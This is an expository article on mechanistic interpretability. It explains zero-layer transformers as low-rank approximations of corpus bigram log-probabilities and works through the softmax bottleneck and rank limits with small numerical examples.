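# Zero-layer transformers as low-rank approximations of corpus bigram statistics

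## What is a zero-layer transformer?

A zero-layer transformer is a language model that has the first and last components of a transformer but none of the layers between them. The transformer is the neural network architecture behind nearly all current large language models. It turns each piece of a text into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a prediction of what comes next. A zero-layer transformer has only two grids of numbers. The first turns the current piece of text into a vector, and the second turns that vector into a score for every piece that might follow. Such a model can learn only how often one piece of text follows another.

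The name and definition used here come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published at the AI company Anthropic in December 2021. Their field is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internal numbers what computation it performs. Large models were too complicated to start with, so they began with the smallest transformer that makes any prediction, then added one layer, and then a second. They spend only a few sentences on the zero-layer case, arguing that the best such model approximates the logarithms of bigram probabilities (a bigram is an ordered pair of adjacent tokens). They also point out that the product of the same two grids reappears in every larger transformer as the "direct path", by which a token's vector reaches the output without going through any layer.

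### Tokens, vectors and scores

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by giving every possible next word a probability. After "so long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. In practice, the units are tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary, whose length is written V. The same word can appear in the vocabulary more than once. Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2*, for the 2019 model of that name, shows "Hello" as token number 15496 at the start of a text and 18435 after a space. These two entries are unrelated until training gives them similar learned values.

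The embedding matrix, W_E, holds a vector e_x for each current token x. Each vector has d coordinates, where d is the width of the model. Finding a token's vector is a lookup, but the chapter *Transformers*, from an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, explains how to write it as a multiplication. A "one-hot" vector represents the token with V entries, all zero except for a 1 at the token's own number. Multiplying this vector by W_E gives e_x, because the zeros cancel every other token's vector. Writing the lookup this way makes the whole model a product of matrices.

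The unembedding matrix, W_U, holds a second vector for each token, u_y, which represents y as a candidate for the next position. The model's raw score for y after x, the logit, is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results):

L[x,y] = u_y · e_x

The V by V grid of all these scores is the logit table. It has one row per current token and one column per next token. Elhage and colleagues write the model as

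T = W_U W_E

where W_E has d rows and V columns, and W_U has V rows and d columns. In their product the next tokens run down the side and the current tokens along the top, so L is the same table turned over: L[x,y] is the entry of W_U W_E in row y and column x.

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns a row of them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x, then

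Q(y|x) = exp(L[x,y]) / Σ_z exp(L[x,z])

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose someone adds the same constant c to every logit in a row. Each exponential grows by the factor exp(c), the total grows by the same factor, and the probabilities stay as they were. This operation is a row shift. Because of it, only the differences between logits in the same row carry any meaning, and two logit tables that look quite different can belong to models with identical predictions.

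W_U and W_E are separate matrices here, whereas many larger transformers, including GPT-2, use weight tying, in which a single matrix does both jobs and u_y equals e_y. Weight tying would severely limit a zero-layer transformer because L[x,y] would always equal L[y,x]. The logit for "Obama" after "Barack", for example, would have to match the logit for "Barack" after "Obama". Transformers with layers avoid this problem because the layers change the vector between the embedding and the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues also warn that, despite the name "unembedding", W_U should not be expected to undo what W_E does, since that would mean predicting the current token again.

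### Why earlier tokens have no effect

A full transformer carries one vector for each position in the text. Its layers contain attention and a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on one vector at a time. Attention is the only component that takes in information from other positions, as *Transformers* notes, and a zero-layer transformer has no attention.

The consequence is visible in the formula. Write a text as one-hot vectors t_1, t_2, up to t_n. The logits for the token after t_n are

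W_U W_E t_n

and the earlier vectors do not occur in the expression. Replace any of them and the logits stay exactly the same. "So long and thanks for" and "what are you waiting for" both end in "for", so the model gives the same probabilities after both. More training cannot help, because training changes the numbers inside W_U and W_E and leaves the formula alone.

Some transformers add a vector p_i for position i to the token's embedding. A zero-layer model built this way has logits u_y · (e_x + p_i), which depend on the token's position in the text but still not on its neighbours. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained use position only inside attention, so a zero-layer model of their kind has no position information.

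### One forward pass by hand

Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Token | As current token (e) | As next token (u) |
|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| a | (1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| cat | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| dog | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) |

The first coordinate handles the alternation between articles and nouns. The second pairs "the" with "cat" and "a" with "dog".

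If the current token is "the", its vector is (1, 1). The dot product of this vector with the vector for "cat" is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. For "dog" it is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and for both articles it is −1. Exponentiating the four logits in the order of the table gives 0.368, 0.368, 7.389 and 1, which add up to 9.125. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.040 for "the", 0.040 for "a", 0.810 for "cat" and 0.110 for "dog".

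Suppose the next token in the text is "cat". The loss at this position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "cat": −log 0.810 = 0.211. If the next token had been "dog", the loss would have been 2.211. The loss is therefore small when the model is confident and right, large when it is confident and wrong, and infinite when it gave a probability of exactly zero to the token that comes next.

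Cross-entropy is the average of this loss over all positions in the corpus, the body of text on which the model trains. If "the" occurs four times, followed by "cat" three times and by "dog" once, the average over those positions is (3 × 0.211 + 2.211) / 4 = 0.711. No model of this kind can get below 0.562 here, the value it would reach by giving "cat" a probability of exactly 0.75 and "dog" exactly 0.25. The difference between 0.711 and 0.562, which is 0.149, is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. KL divergence is the extra cross-entropy that results from predicting with one distribution when another is true. Training makes many small changes to the numbers in W_E and W_U, each meant to lower the cross-entropy.

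One could compute 0.75 and 0.25 directly by counting pairs and dividing. Bigram models built this way long predate neural networks. They usually include smoothing, which moves some probability from pairs in the corpus to pairs missing from it. The zero-layer transformer instead computes its probabilities from a table of logits that it never stores in full.

### Biases and layer normalisation

Elhage and colleagues leave two components of real transformers out of their equations. The first is the bias, a learned constant. An output bias adds a number b_y to the logit of y whatever the current token is, which can capture the fact that "the" is common everywhere. Leaving biases out matters little, because a model without them can produce the same logits with one extra unit of width, by setting one coordinate of every embedding to 1 and the matching coordinate of u_y to b_y.

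Layer normalisation rescales a vector before the next component uses it. It subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset. This is hard to analyse in a deep network because the scaling depends on the whole context. In a zero-layer transformer, the vector for a given token is always the same, and so is its normalised version, so we can write the normalised vectors into W_E and drop the operation. However, normalised vectors all have the same length before the gain and offset, so a model with layer normalisation cannot make one token's predictions sharper than another's just by giving the first token a longer embedding.

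### The size of the table

GPT-2 is a realistic example of vocabulary size and width. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) reports a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a width of 768 for the smallest of its four models. Elhage and colleagues typically used the same width, with a vocabulary of about 50,000.

With V = 50,257 and d = 768, each of the two matrices holds 50,257 × 768 = 38,597,376 numbers, for a total of 77,194,752 trainable parameters. These produce a logit table with 50,257 × 50,257 = 2,525,766,049 entries, or roughly 33 logits per parameter. Predicting the next token takes only one row, so a computer never has to write out the whole table. But the entries share parameters, so none can change on its own. Changing one coordinate of e_x shifts the logits of nearly every next token after x, and changing one coordinate of u_y shifts the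 logit of y after nearly every current token.

Newer, larger vocabularies make the mismatch worse at a given width. The tutorial *Chapter 2 · Tokenization* gives the vocabulary of Qwen3.5, a recent model, as about 248,320 tokens. A full table for that vocabulary would have about 62 billion entries.

*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (Nanda) defines a bottleneck as a short vector between two larger spaces, and suggests thinking of it as the middle step in multiplying by a compressed version of a bigger matrix. A zero-layer transformer fits this description because it maps each of V possible inputs to a vector of d coordinates, then maps that vector to scores for V possible outputs. The resulting limit on which next-token distributions the model can express is called the softmax bottleneck.

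### Rank and singular value decomposition

The rank of a table is the smallest number of coordinates per token needed to write the table exactly as dot products. A model of width d can only produce logit tables of rank d or less. The four-token table above has rank two. It cannot have rank one, because with a single coordinate per token every row would be a multiple of every other row, and the row for "the" (−1, −1, 2, 0) is not a multiple of the row for "cat" (1, 1, −1, −1).

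The coordinates are not unique. Doubling the first coordinate of every e and halving the first coordinate of every u leaves every dot product unchanged. More generally, any invertible d by d matrix M gives another pair of matrices, W_U M⁻¹ and M W_E, with the same product. A single coordinate of an embedding therefore has no meaning on its own, and it is safer to study the table of dot products than the vectors that produce it.

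Singular value decomposition, or SVD, is a standard way of taking a table apart that does not depend on this choice. It splits any table into a sum of rank-one parts, ordered by size. Each part consists of a pattern over the rows, a pattern over the columns, and a non-negative number, the singular value, that gives the part its weight. The patterns have length one, and those of different parts are perpendicular to each other. For the example the split looks like this, with the next tokens in the order the, a, cat, dog:

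| Current token | Logits | First part (singular value 4) | Second part (singular value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | −1, −1, 2, 0 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, −1 |
| a | −1, −1, 0, 2 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, −1, 1 |
| cat | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| dog | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The rank is the number of parts with a singular value above zero. The squares of the singular values are 16 and 4, which add up to 20, the sum of the squares of all sixteen logits. By that measure, the first part accounts for four fifths of the table.

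The decomposition is useful for compression because, by a classical theorem, the sum of the k largest parts is the table of rank k with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original. In this example, a model of width one could hold only the first part. It would still predict nouns after articles, but after "the" it would assign "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.440 each, and its loss on "the cat" would rise from 0.211 to 0.820. Training minimizes cross-entropy rather than squared differences, so it may produce a different table of the same rank. A table over GPT-2's vocabulary can have up to 50,257 parts, and a model of width 768 has room for 768 of them.

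## Why does the best table hold the logarithms of bigram probabilities?

Suppose that d equals V, so that width doesn't limit the model. The model can then produce any logit table, because W_E can be the identity matrix, which gives each token its own coordinate, and W_U can hold the desired logits. We can therefore solve for the best table exactly. The solution is a table of log bigram probabilities, as Elhage and colleagues claim, though it is not unique and pairs that never occur complicate it.

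### Sorting the loss by current token

Two positions in the corpus with the same current token and the same next token contribute the same amount, −log Q(y|x), to the training loss. So one can sort the positions by current token, then by next token, and work with frequencies. Let P(x) be the share of positions at which x is the current token, and P(y|x) the share of those positions at which y comes next. Then

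loss = − Σ_x P(x) Σ_y P(y|x) log Q(y|x)

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) also groups the training text by distinct context, but for language models in general. For a model that reads long contexts, "She is excellent at her role as a" is one context with its own set of next words, such as "doctor" and "lawyer". A zero-layer transformer groups it with every other text that ends in "a", so it never has more than V groups.

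Adding and subtracting log P(y|x) inside the sum splits the loss in two:

loss = H + Σ_x P(x) KL(P(·|x) || Q(·|x))

H = − Σ_x P(x) Σ_y P(y|x) log P(y|x)

KL(P(·|x) || Q(·|x)) = Σ_y P(y|x) log [P(y|x) / Q(y|x)]

H is the conditional entropy of the corpus, the average uncertainty about the next token for someone who knows the current one. It does not contain Q, so training cannot change it. The KL terms do contain Q, and they are never negative. To see why, use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Summing over the tokens y that do occur after x,

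−KL = Σ_y P(y|x) log [Q(y|x) / P(y|x)] ≤ Σ_y [Q(y|x) − P(y|x)] ≤ 0

and both inequalities become equalities only if Q(y|x) = P(y|x) for every y. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the bigram probabilities of the corpus, and its lowest value is H.

This argument assumes nothing about the model except that Q depends only on x. The lower bound H on the loss therefore applies to any predictor that sees only the current token, whatever its size. Adding a deep feed-forward network between the embedding and the unembedding would not reduce the training loss below H.

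### The floor for a small text

The text "the cat the cat the cat a cat the dog a dog the" has twelve bigrams. As in the earlier example, "cat" follows "the" three times and "dog" follows it once. The last column of this table is for the width-two model with invented embeddings from that example.

| Current token | Counts of the, a, cat, dog as next token | P(x) | Entropy of the row | KL of the invented model |
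|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0, 0, 3, 1 | 4/12 | 0.562 | 0.149 |
| a | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2/12 | 0.693 | 0.518 |
| cat | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 4/12 | 0.562 | 0.258 |
| dog | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2/12 | 0.693 | 0.127 |

The row entropies, weighted by P(x), add up to H = 0.606 nats (the nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The weighted KL terms add up to 0.243, so the invented model has a loss of 0.849 on this text. Its worst row is the one for "a", which gives "dog" a probability of 0.81 and "cat" 0.11, although each follows "a" once in the text. A uniform guess over the four tokens would have a loss of log 4 = 1.386.

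H depends on the training text and can be lower than the real uncertainty in the language. A token that occurs only once has a single successor, so its row has zero entropy, and the best table predicts that successor with certainty. More text reduces this problem slowly. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, consider a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens in which the kth most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law). They estimate that even if successive tokens were independent, the rarest token would follow itself only once per billion tokens. That estimate seems to leave out the constant that makes the frequencies sum to one. Including it gives about once per 100 billion. The best table is therefore the best for the training text, and it differs most from the best table for new text in the rows for rare tokens.

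A model that reads more of the text has a lower floor on its loss. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write H_n for the conditional entropy of the next token given the last n tokens, so the floor for a zero-layer transformer is H_1. They could not compute H_n by counting for long contexts, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n, so they used the losses of well-trained transformers as upper bounds. Over short contexts, these losses fell roughly as n^−0.325 on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and as n^−0.265 on Wikipedia articles. At those rates, each doubling of the context cuts the loss by about 20% on TinyStories and 17% on Wikipedia.

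Larger transformers pass near the bigram optimum before they learn to use more context. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters and tracked the cross-entropy between its predictions and the bigram frequencies of the corpus. The cross-entropy reached its minimum after about 900 steps, 0.3 nats above the entropy of the bigram distribution. Around then the model began to use earlier tokens and learn longer sequences. The remaining 0.3 nats could have come from limited width, too little training, or the model already starting to use context, and the measurement cannot distinguish these causes.

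### From probabilities to logits

So far the result concerns probabilities. Write Z_x for the sum of the exponentials in row x, so that Q(y|x) = exp(L[x,y]) / Z_x. Taking logarithms gives L[x,y] = log Q(y|x) + log Z_x, and at the optimum

L[x,y] = log P(y|x) + c_x

where c_x can be any constant, because a row shift leaves the probabilities alone. The corpus determines only differences within a row:

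L[x,y] − L[x,z] = log [P(y|x) / P(z|x)]

Thrampoulidis states the condition for matching the observed probabilities as a set of equations, each of which sets the difference between two successors' logits equal to the log of the ratio of their probabilities. A row with S different observed successors has S − 1 independent equations. In the small text, "cat" is three times as likely as "dog" after "the", so its logit must be higher by log 3 = 1.099. The invented model has a difference of 2, which makes "cat" 7.4 times as likely.

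When c_x = 0, the entries are the log-probabilities. If c_x is the logarithm of the number of times x occurs, they are the logarithms of the raw bigram counts, and if c_x = log P(x), they are the logarithms of the joint probabilities P(x,y). All three tables make identical predictions, so comparing a trained table with corpus statistics entry by entry can show large discrepancies that have no effect on the predictions.

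The logarithm comes from the softmax. Cross-entropy only makes Q = P the optimum, as do other losses, such as the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot vector of the next token. Kunstner and Bach study a bigram model without a softmax, in which a V by V matrix predicts the next token's one-hot vector directly from the current token's, with squared error as the loss. The best matrix holds the probabilities P(y|x) themselves.

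A table of logarithms gives rare pairs more weight than a table of probabilities does. Halving a probability from 0.5 to 0.25 changes the entry in a table of probabilities by 0.25, while halving one from 0.0002 to 0.0001 changes it by only 0.0001. In a table of logarithms, both changes are 0.693. This doesn't affect what a full-width model can represent, but it matters when a narrow model has to compress the table.

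### Common tokens and particular pairs

Some of what the table holds has nothing to do with pairs. If P(y) is the share of positions at which y is the next token, then

log P(y|x) = log P(y) + PMI(x,y)

PMI(x,y) = log [P(x,y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The first term measures how common y is and is the same in every row. The second is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often y follows x than it would if the two were independent. It is positive if y follows x more often than that, negative if less often, and zero if the current token makes no difference. In the small text, "the cat" has a PMI of log 2.25 = 0.811, and "a dog" has a PMI of log 3 = 1.099. The PMI of "a dog" is higher, even though that pair occurs once and "the cat" three times, because "dog" is a rarer word.

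A table with only the first term has rank one. Every row is the same list of unigram (single-token) log-frequencies, so the prediction doesn't depend on the input. This is equivalent to an output bias b_y = log P(y), which takes up one coordinate. On the small text its loss is 1.330, barely below the 1.386 of a uniform guess. The remaining gap to the floor of 0.606 is 0.724, which is exactly the average PMI over the twelve bigrams.

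The unigram term reduces the loss far more in natural language, because token frequencies are far less even. For 30,000 tokens that follow Zipf's law exactly, the loss is 10.31 nats with a uniform guess and 7.26 with the unigram table, so one coordinate per token lowers the loss by about 3 nats.

The row shifts also form a rank-one table, in which the current token x has coordinate c_x and every next token has coordinate 1. A different choice of constants therefore changes the rank of the optimal table by at most one.

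Subtracting log P(y), by contrast, changes each column by its own amount, so it changes the predictions. A model that used PMI alone as its logits would overestimate the probability of rare tokens. After "a" in the small text, it would give "dog" a probability of two thirds and "cat" one third, when the correct probability is one half for each.

### Pairs that never occur

If y never follows x, then P(y|x) = 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. A table with only finite entries still gives the pair a positive probability after the softmax, because the exponential of a finite number is positive. Thrampoulidis proves that in this case every model with finite weights has a loss strictly above H. The loss can get arbitrarily close to H, but only as the weights grow without limit.

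The row for "the" shows how this works. Set the logit of "cat" to log 3 and that of "dog" to 0, which gives the correct ratio, and set the logits of the two articles to −R. The exponentials add up to 4 + 2exp(−R), and the KL divergence of the row is

log(1 + exp(−R)/2)

The excess is 0.405 for R = 0, 0.0034 for R = 5 and 0.00002 for R = 10. Increasing R by 1 divides it by about 2.7, but no value of R removes it.

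The same thing happens under gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a single logit is

P(x) [Q(y|x) − P(y|x)]

For a pair that occurs in the corpus, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is zero when the model's probability is right. For an absent pair, the derivative is P(x) Q(y|x), which is always positive, so every step lowers the logit, by smaller amounts as Q shrinks. Thrampoulidis proves that when the embeddings are fixed and rich enough to fit the data, as one-hot vectors are, the loss under gradient descent converges to H while the size of the weights goes to infinity. The differences between the logits of observed successors converge to the finite values given above.

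Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, extend the analysis to models that learn both sets of vectors. They study a model with one free vector for each distinct context. When every context is a single token, this is a zero-layer transformer. They note that setting the gradient to zero, the step by which Levy and Goldberg (2014) identified the table behind early word embeddings, has no finite solution when some counts are zero. Instead they add a small penalty on large weights and follow the solution as the penalty shrinks to nothing. For widths of at least V, the logit table approaches the form

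L ≈ L_in + R · L_mm

where R grows without limit. L_in is finite and holds the log-ratios between observed successors. L_mm separates observed from unobserved successors, and depends only on which pairs occur, however often they do.

In the small text, L_mm is proportional to a matrix whose rows are −1, −1, 1, 1 for the two articles and 1, 1, −1, −1 for the two nouns. This matrix has rank one and represents the alternation between articles and nouns. As it comes to dominate, the embeddings of "the" and "a" turn towards the same direction, because both words are followed only by "cat" and "dog". Only the finite part still reflects that one article is followed by "cat" three times as often as by "dog", while the other is followed by both equally often.

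Zhao and colleagues compared such predictions with a four-layer transformer trained on simplified TinyStories text until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the entropy. The angles between its learned vectors looked much like the predicted ones. But the model's width of 128 exceeded its vocabulary of 104 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with a width far below V.

Absent pairs make up nearly all of a realistic table. Even if no pair ever repeated, a corpus of 100 million tokens could fill at most 4% of the table for GPT-2's vocabulary. Training stops after a finite number of steps, so the entries for absent pairs are finite, and their size depends on how long training ran. In a full-width table stored entry by entry, these values don't indicate which absent pairs are plausible, because two tokens that never follow x get exactly the same updates if they start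 from the same logit.

### A full-width table trained by gradient descent

Karpathy fits the same bigram model twice, once by counting and once by training, in *The spelled-out intro to language modeling*, a lecture from his course *zero to hero*. His corpus is a list of about 32,000 names, which contains about 228,000 bigrams. The tokens are the 26 letters and one marker for both the beginning and end of a name, so V = 27.

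Counting the pairs and dividing each row by its total gives a loss of 2.45 on the training names. By the argument above, this is the conditional entropy of the corpus, and no bigram model can achieve a lower loss on it. A uniform guess gives a loss of log 27 = 3.30.

The second model is a 27 by 27 matrix of weights, initially random, that serves as the logit table. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy brought the loss to 2.47 after 100 steps and to about 2.46 or 2.45 after 100 more. Sampling from the trained model produced the same names as sampling from the counts. The trained model's loss matches the loss from the counts to about two decimal places, and it approaches that value from above because no table can have a lower loss.

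The trained weights equal the logarithms of the counts only up to a constant c_x added to each row, though Karpathy describes them as the logarithms themselves. Because P and Q both sum to one, the slopes in each row sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of a row. The constants c_x therefore depend on the random starting values, and only the differences within rows come from the names.

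The counted model and the trained matrix also differ on pairs that never occur in the data. No name in the list has a "q" after a "j", so the counted model gives "jq" a probability of zero and has an infinite loss on the invented name "andrejq". (Karpathy fixes this with smoothing: he adds one to every count, which raises the training loss to about 2.47.) The trained matrix has a finite logit for "jq", so it gives the pair a small positive probability, which more training would keep reducing.

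## What does a width smaller than the vocabulary make impossible?

With a width of V, training can set every logit independently. With a smaller width it cannot, and linear algebra gives the exact limits. Write e_x[k] for the kth coordinate of the embedding of x, and r_k for the list of the kth coordinates of all V unembedding vectors. The row of the logit table for x is then

e_x[1] r_1 + e_x[2] r_2 + … + e_x[d] r_d

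Every row of the table is a linear combination of the same d lists, with coefficients given by the embedding. Among any d + 1 rows, at least one is therefore a combination of the others, so the table has rank at most d. At GPT-2's size, if 768 rows are independent, each of the other 49,489 is a combination of them. The bound holds for any weights, trained or not. It also applies to larger models, because they end with the same multiplication. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives the bound for the logits of any collection of inputs to a transformer.

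The model's log-probabilities can have a rank one higher than its logits. Each row of log Q(y|x) is a row of logits minus the constant log Z_x, so it is a weighted sum of the d lists and one more list whose entries are all 1. In the invented four-token model from earlier, the logit table has rank two, and its rows for "the" and "a" plus twice its row for "cat" add up to zero in every column. The same sum in the log-probability table gives −8.06 in every column, so that table has rank three.

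### Which tables fit exactly

In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) asked when a softmax model can exactly match a given set of next-token distributions. They assume every probability is positive and put the true log-probabilities in a table A, with one row per context. Adding a constant to each row of A leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so they define F(A) as the set of all tables made this way, including A itself. A model of width d can match the distributions only if F(A) contains a table of rank d or less.

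Row shifts barely change the rank. Take any two tables A_1 and A_2 in F(A). Each row of A_1 is the same row of A_2 plus a multiple of the all-ones row. So if k rows of A_2 are enough to build the rest of A_2, those k rows and the all-ones row are enough to build A_1, and the rank of A_1 is at most k + 1. The same argument works with the two tables swapped, so their ranks differ by at most one. No table in F(A) can then have a rank below rank(A) − 1, which gives the theorem:

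if d < rank(A) − 1, no choice of weights gives an exact fit.

Yang and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which compute a vector for each long context. To show that a large enough width is also sufficient, they had to assume that the network could give any context any vector. A zero-layer transformer meets this condition by construction, because W_E stores a separate vector for every current token. A then has one row per current token, which makes it the V by V log-probability table, and an exact fit exists if and only if d is at least the smallest rank of any matrix in F(A).

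Subtracting each row's average from its entries gives a centred table, which has the smallest rank in F(A). Every table in F(A) gives the same centred table, which is itself in F(A), and the subtraction cannot raise the rank because it amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix. Each row of the centred table sums to zero, so its rank is at most V − 1. A width of V − 1 is therefore always enough when all probabilities are positive.

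*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives a short modern version of the proof but ends with a slightly different condition: an exact fit exists if and only if rank(A) ≤ d + 1. The "if" half is false. Suppose there are three tokens, and the next-token probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 after the first and third tokens and 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 after the second. The log-probability table has rank two, so the condition would allow a width of one. But with one coordinate, the first row requires the second and third tokens to have equal unembeddings, and the second row requires them to differ. The centred table also has rank two, which is the width the model needs.

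The theorem assumes positive probabilities, but most pairs never occur in a raw corpus. No finite weights can exactly fit a row containing a zero, whatever the width, so the useful question is whether the loss can get arbitrarily close to its floor H. Part of the theorem still applies to any block of current tokens and next tokens in which every pair occurs. If a series of width-d models approaches the corpus probabilities, its log-ratios inside the block approach those of the corpus. A limit of tables of rank at most d also has rank at most d, so the block's centred log-probabilities must have rank at most d. Only a block with at least d + 1 rows and d + 2 columns can violate this condition. Yang and colleagues conjectured that natural language needs a rank far above the usual widths, but the theorem doesn't settle this because the answer depends on the data.

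### Equations that hold after every token

The rank bound also has a form that applies to one row at a time. Choose a coefficient a_y for each token such that the coefficients sum to zero and the weighted sum of the unembeddings, Σ_y a_y u_y, is also zero. Then

Σ_y a_y log Q(y|x) = (Σ_y a_y u_y) · e_x − (Σ_y a_y) log Z_x = 0

for every current token x. The embedding drops out, so no value of e_x can break the equation. For an exact fit, the corpus probabilities P(y|x) must satisfy it too, in all V rows.

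There are V unknown coefficients. The weighted sum of the unembeddings must be zero, which gives d equations, one per coordinate. The coefficients must also sum to zero, which gives one more. That leaves at least V − d − 1 independent solutions, each of which is a separate constraint on the predictions. For V = 50,257 and d = 768, there are at least 49,488 such constraints.

*Sigsoftmax* (Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same count by showing that, with a fixed W_U, every list of log-probabilities a softmax can output lies in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions. The d lists of unembedding coordinates and the all-ones list span this space. At GPT-2's size, it has at most 769 dimensions out of 50,257.

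The invented model has four tokens and a width of two, so it has one constraint. Its unembeddings for "the" and "a" are identical, so coefficients of 1 and −1 on those two tokens satisfy both conditions. The model must therefore give "the" and "a" equal probabilities after every token, but in the twelve-bigram text "the" follows "cat" three times as often as "a" does.

Other unembeddings of the same width do much better. Put the four at the corners of a square:

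| Token | As current token (e) | As next token (u) |
|---|---|---|
| the | (R, ½ log 3) | (−1, 1) |
| a | (R, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| cat | (−R, ½ log 3) | (1, 1) |
| dog | (−R, 0) | (1, −1) |

There is still one constraint, but now it is

Q(cat|x) Q(a|x) = Q(dog|x) Q(the|x)

After "the", this fixes the ratio of "a" to "the" at one third, the same as the ratio of "dog" to "cat". Neither article ever follows "the" in the text, so a large R makes both probabilities tiny and their ratio hardly matters. The KL divergence of every row is log(1 + exp(−2R)), which is 0.0025 for R = 3, so increasing R brings the loss arbitrarily close to its floor of 0.606. The width sets the minimum number of constraints, and the unembeddings determine which predictions those constraints affect.

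### Three tokens on a line

The smallest example in which a constraint does real damage has three tokens and a width of one. Let the unembeddings be −1, 0 and 1, and call the tokens left, middle and right. The coefficients 1, −2 and 1 sum to zero, and so does the weighted sum of the unembeddings. Hence, after every current token,

log Q(left) + log Q(right) = 2 log Q(middle)

so the probability of the middle token is always the geometric mean of the other two. An embedding of 0 gives each token one third. An embedding of 1 gives 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The model can make either outer token nearly certain, but it cannot split the probability equally between them, because the geometric mean of 1/2 and 1/2 is another 1/2 and the total would be 1.5.

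Moving the unembeddings along the line does not help. One token's unembedding always lies between the other two or coincides with one of them, so its logit lies between theirs. If one current token needs an equal split between the first and second tokens, another between the second and third, and another between the first and third, a model of width one gets at least one of these rows wrong. With a width of two, the three unembeddings can form a triangle. V − d − 1 is then zero, and the model can produce any set of positive probabilities.

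*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (Ganea, Gelly and colleagues, 2019) gives a theorem for the lowest loss possible in a single context with fixed unembeddings. The lowest cross-entropy that any embedding can reach equals the largest entropy of any distribution with the same probability-weighted average of the unembedding vectors as the true distribution. On the line, an equal split between left and right has an average of 0. The uniform distribution has the same average and the largest entropy, log 3, so the best loss for this row is 1.099, compared with 0.693 for an exact fit. A row of the model can therefore match d averages of the true distribution, and is otherwise as even as those averages permit.

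The middle token also can never be the single most likely next token. Its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(t) + exp(−t)) for an embedding t, which never exceeds one third, so it can at best tie. *Stolen Probability* describes the general case. If one token's unembedding is a weighted average of others', with positive weights that sum to one, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so at least one of the others has a logit as high or higher. A token whose unembedding lies inside the region that the others enclose therefore never has the highest probability on its own.

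The rank limit applies to the logarithms and does not carry over to the probabilities. With embeddings of −1, 0 and 1 for its three current tokens, the width-one model has these probabilities:

| Embedding of current token | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |

No row is a combination of the other two, so this table has rank three even though the logit table has rank one. The rank of a bigram probability table is therefore a poor guide to the width a softmax model needs.

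### What two coordinates still allow

Godey and Artzi prove that a width of two is enough to give every context's most likely next token its correct probability, to any precision, whatever the vocabulary size. For a zero-layer transformer, the construction places the unembeddings at different points on the unit circle. The embedding of each token x has length α and points towards the unembedding of x's most likely successor. As α grows from 0, where all V tokens are equally likely, the probability of that successor rises continuously from 1/V towards 1. It passes through the correct value because the most likely of V tokens always has a probability of at least 1/V.

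The construction leaves no control over the rest of the row, where a token's probability depends only on its distance around the circle from the chosen token. It also needs enormous weights because neighbouring tokens are so close together. With 50,257 equally spaced tokens, α would have to be about 128 million to make the chosen token 2.7 times as likely as the one beside it. The result therefore shows what a narrow model can express in principle, but it is weak evidence about trained models.

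More coordinates allow control over more tokens. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) derive bounds under which even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the top tokens. This is compatible with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which is about matching every entry exactly, including the many tiny ones.

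### Changing the output step

Kanai and colleagues attribute the limit to the exponential in the softmax. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so log-probabilities are linear in the embedding apart from the constant log Z_x. Their sigsoftmax multiplies each exponential by a sigmoid (an S-shaped function from 0 to 1). The logarithm of that product is not linear, so the resulting table can have rank above d + 1. Yang and colleagues instead average the probabilities from several softmaxes, which also removes the bound.

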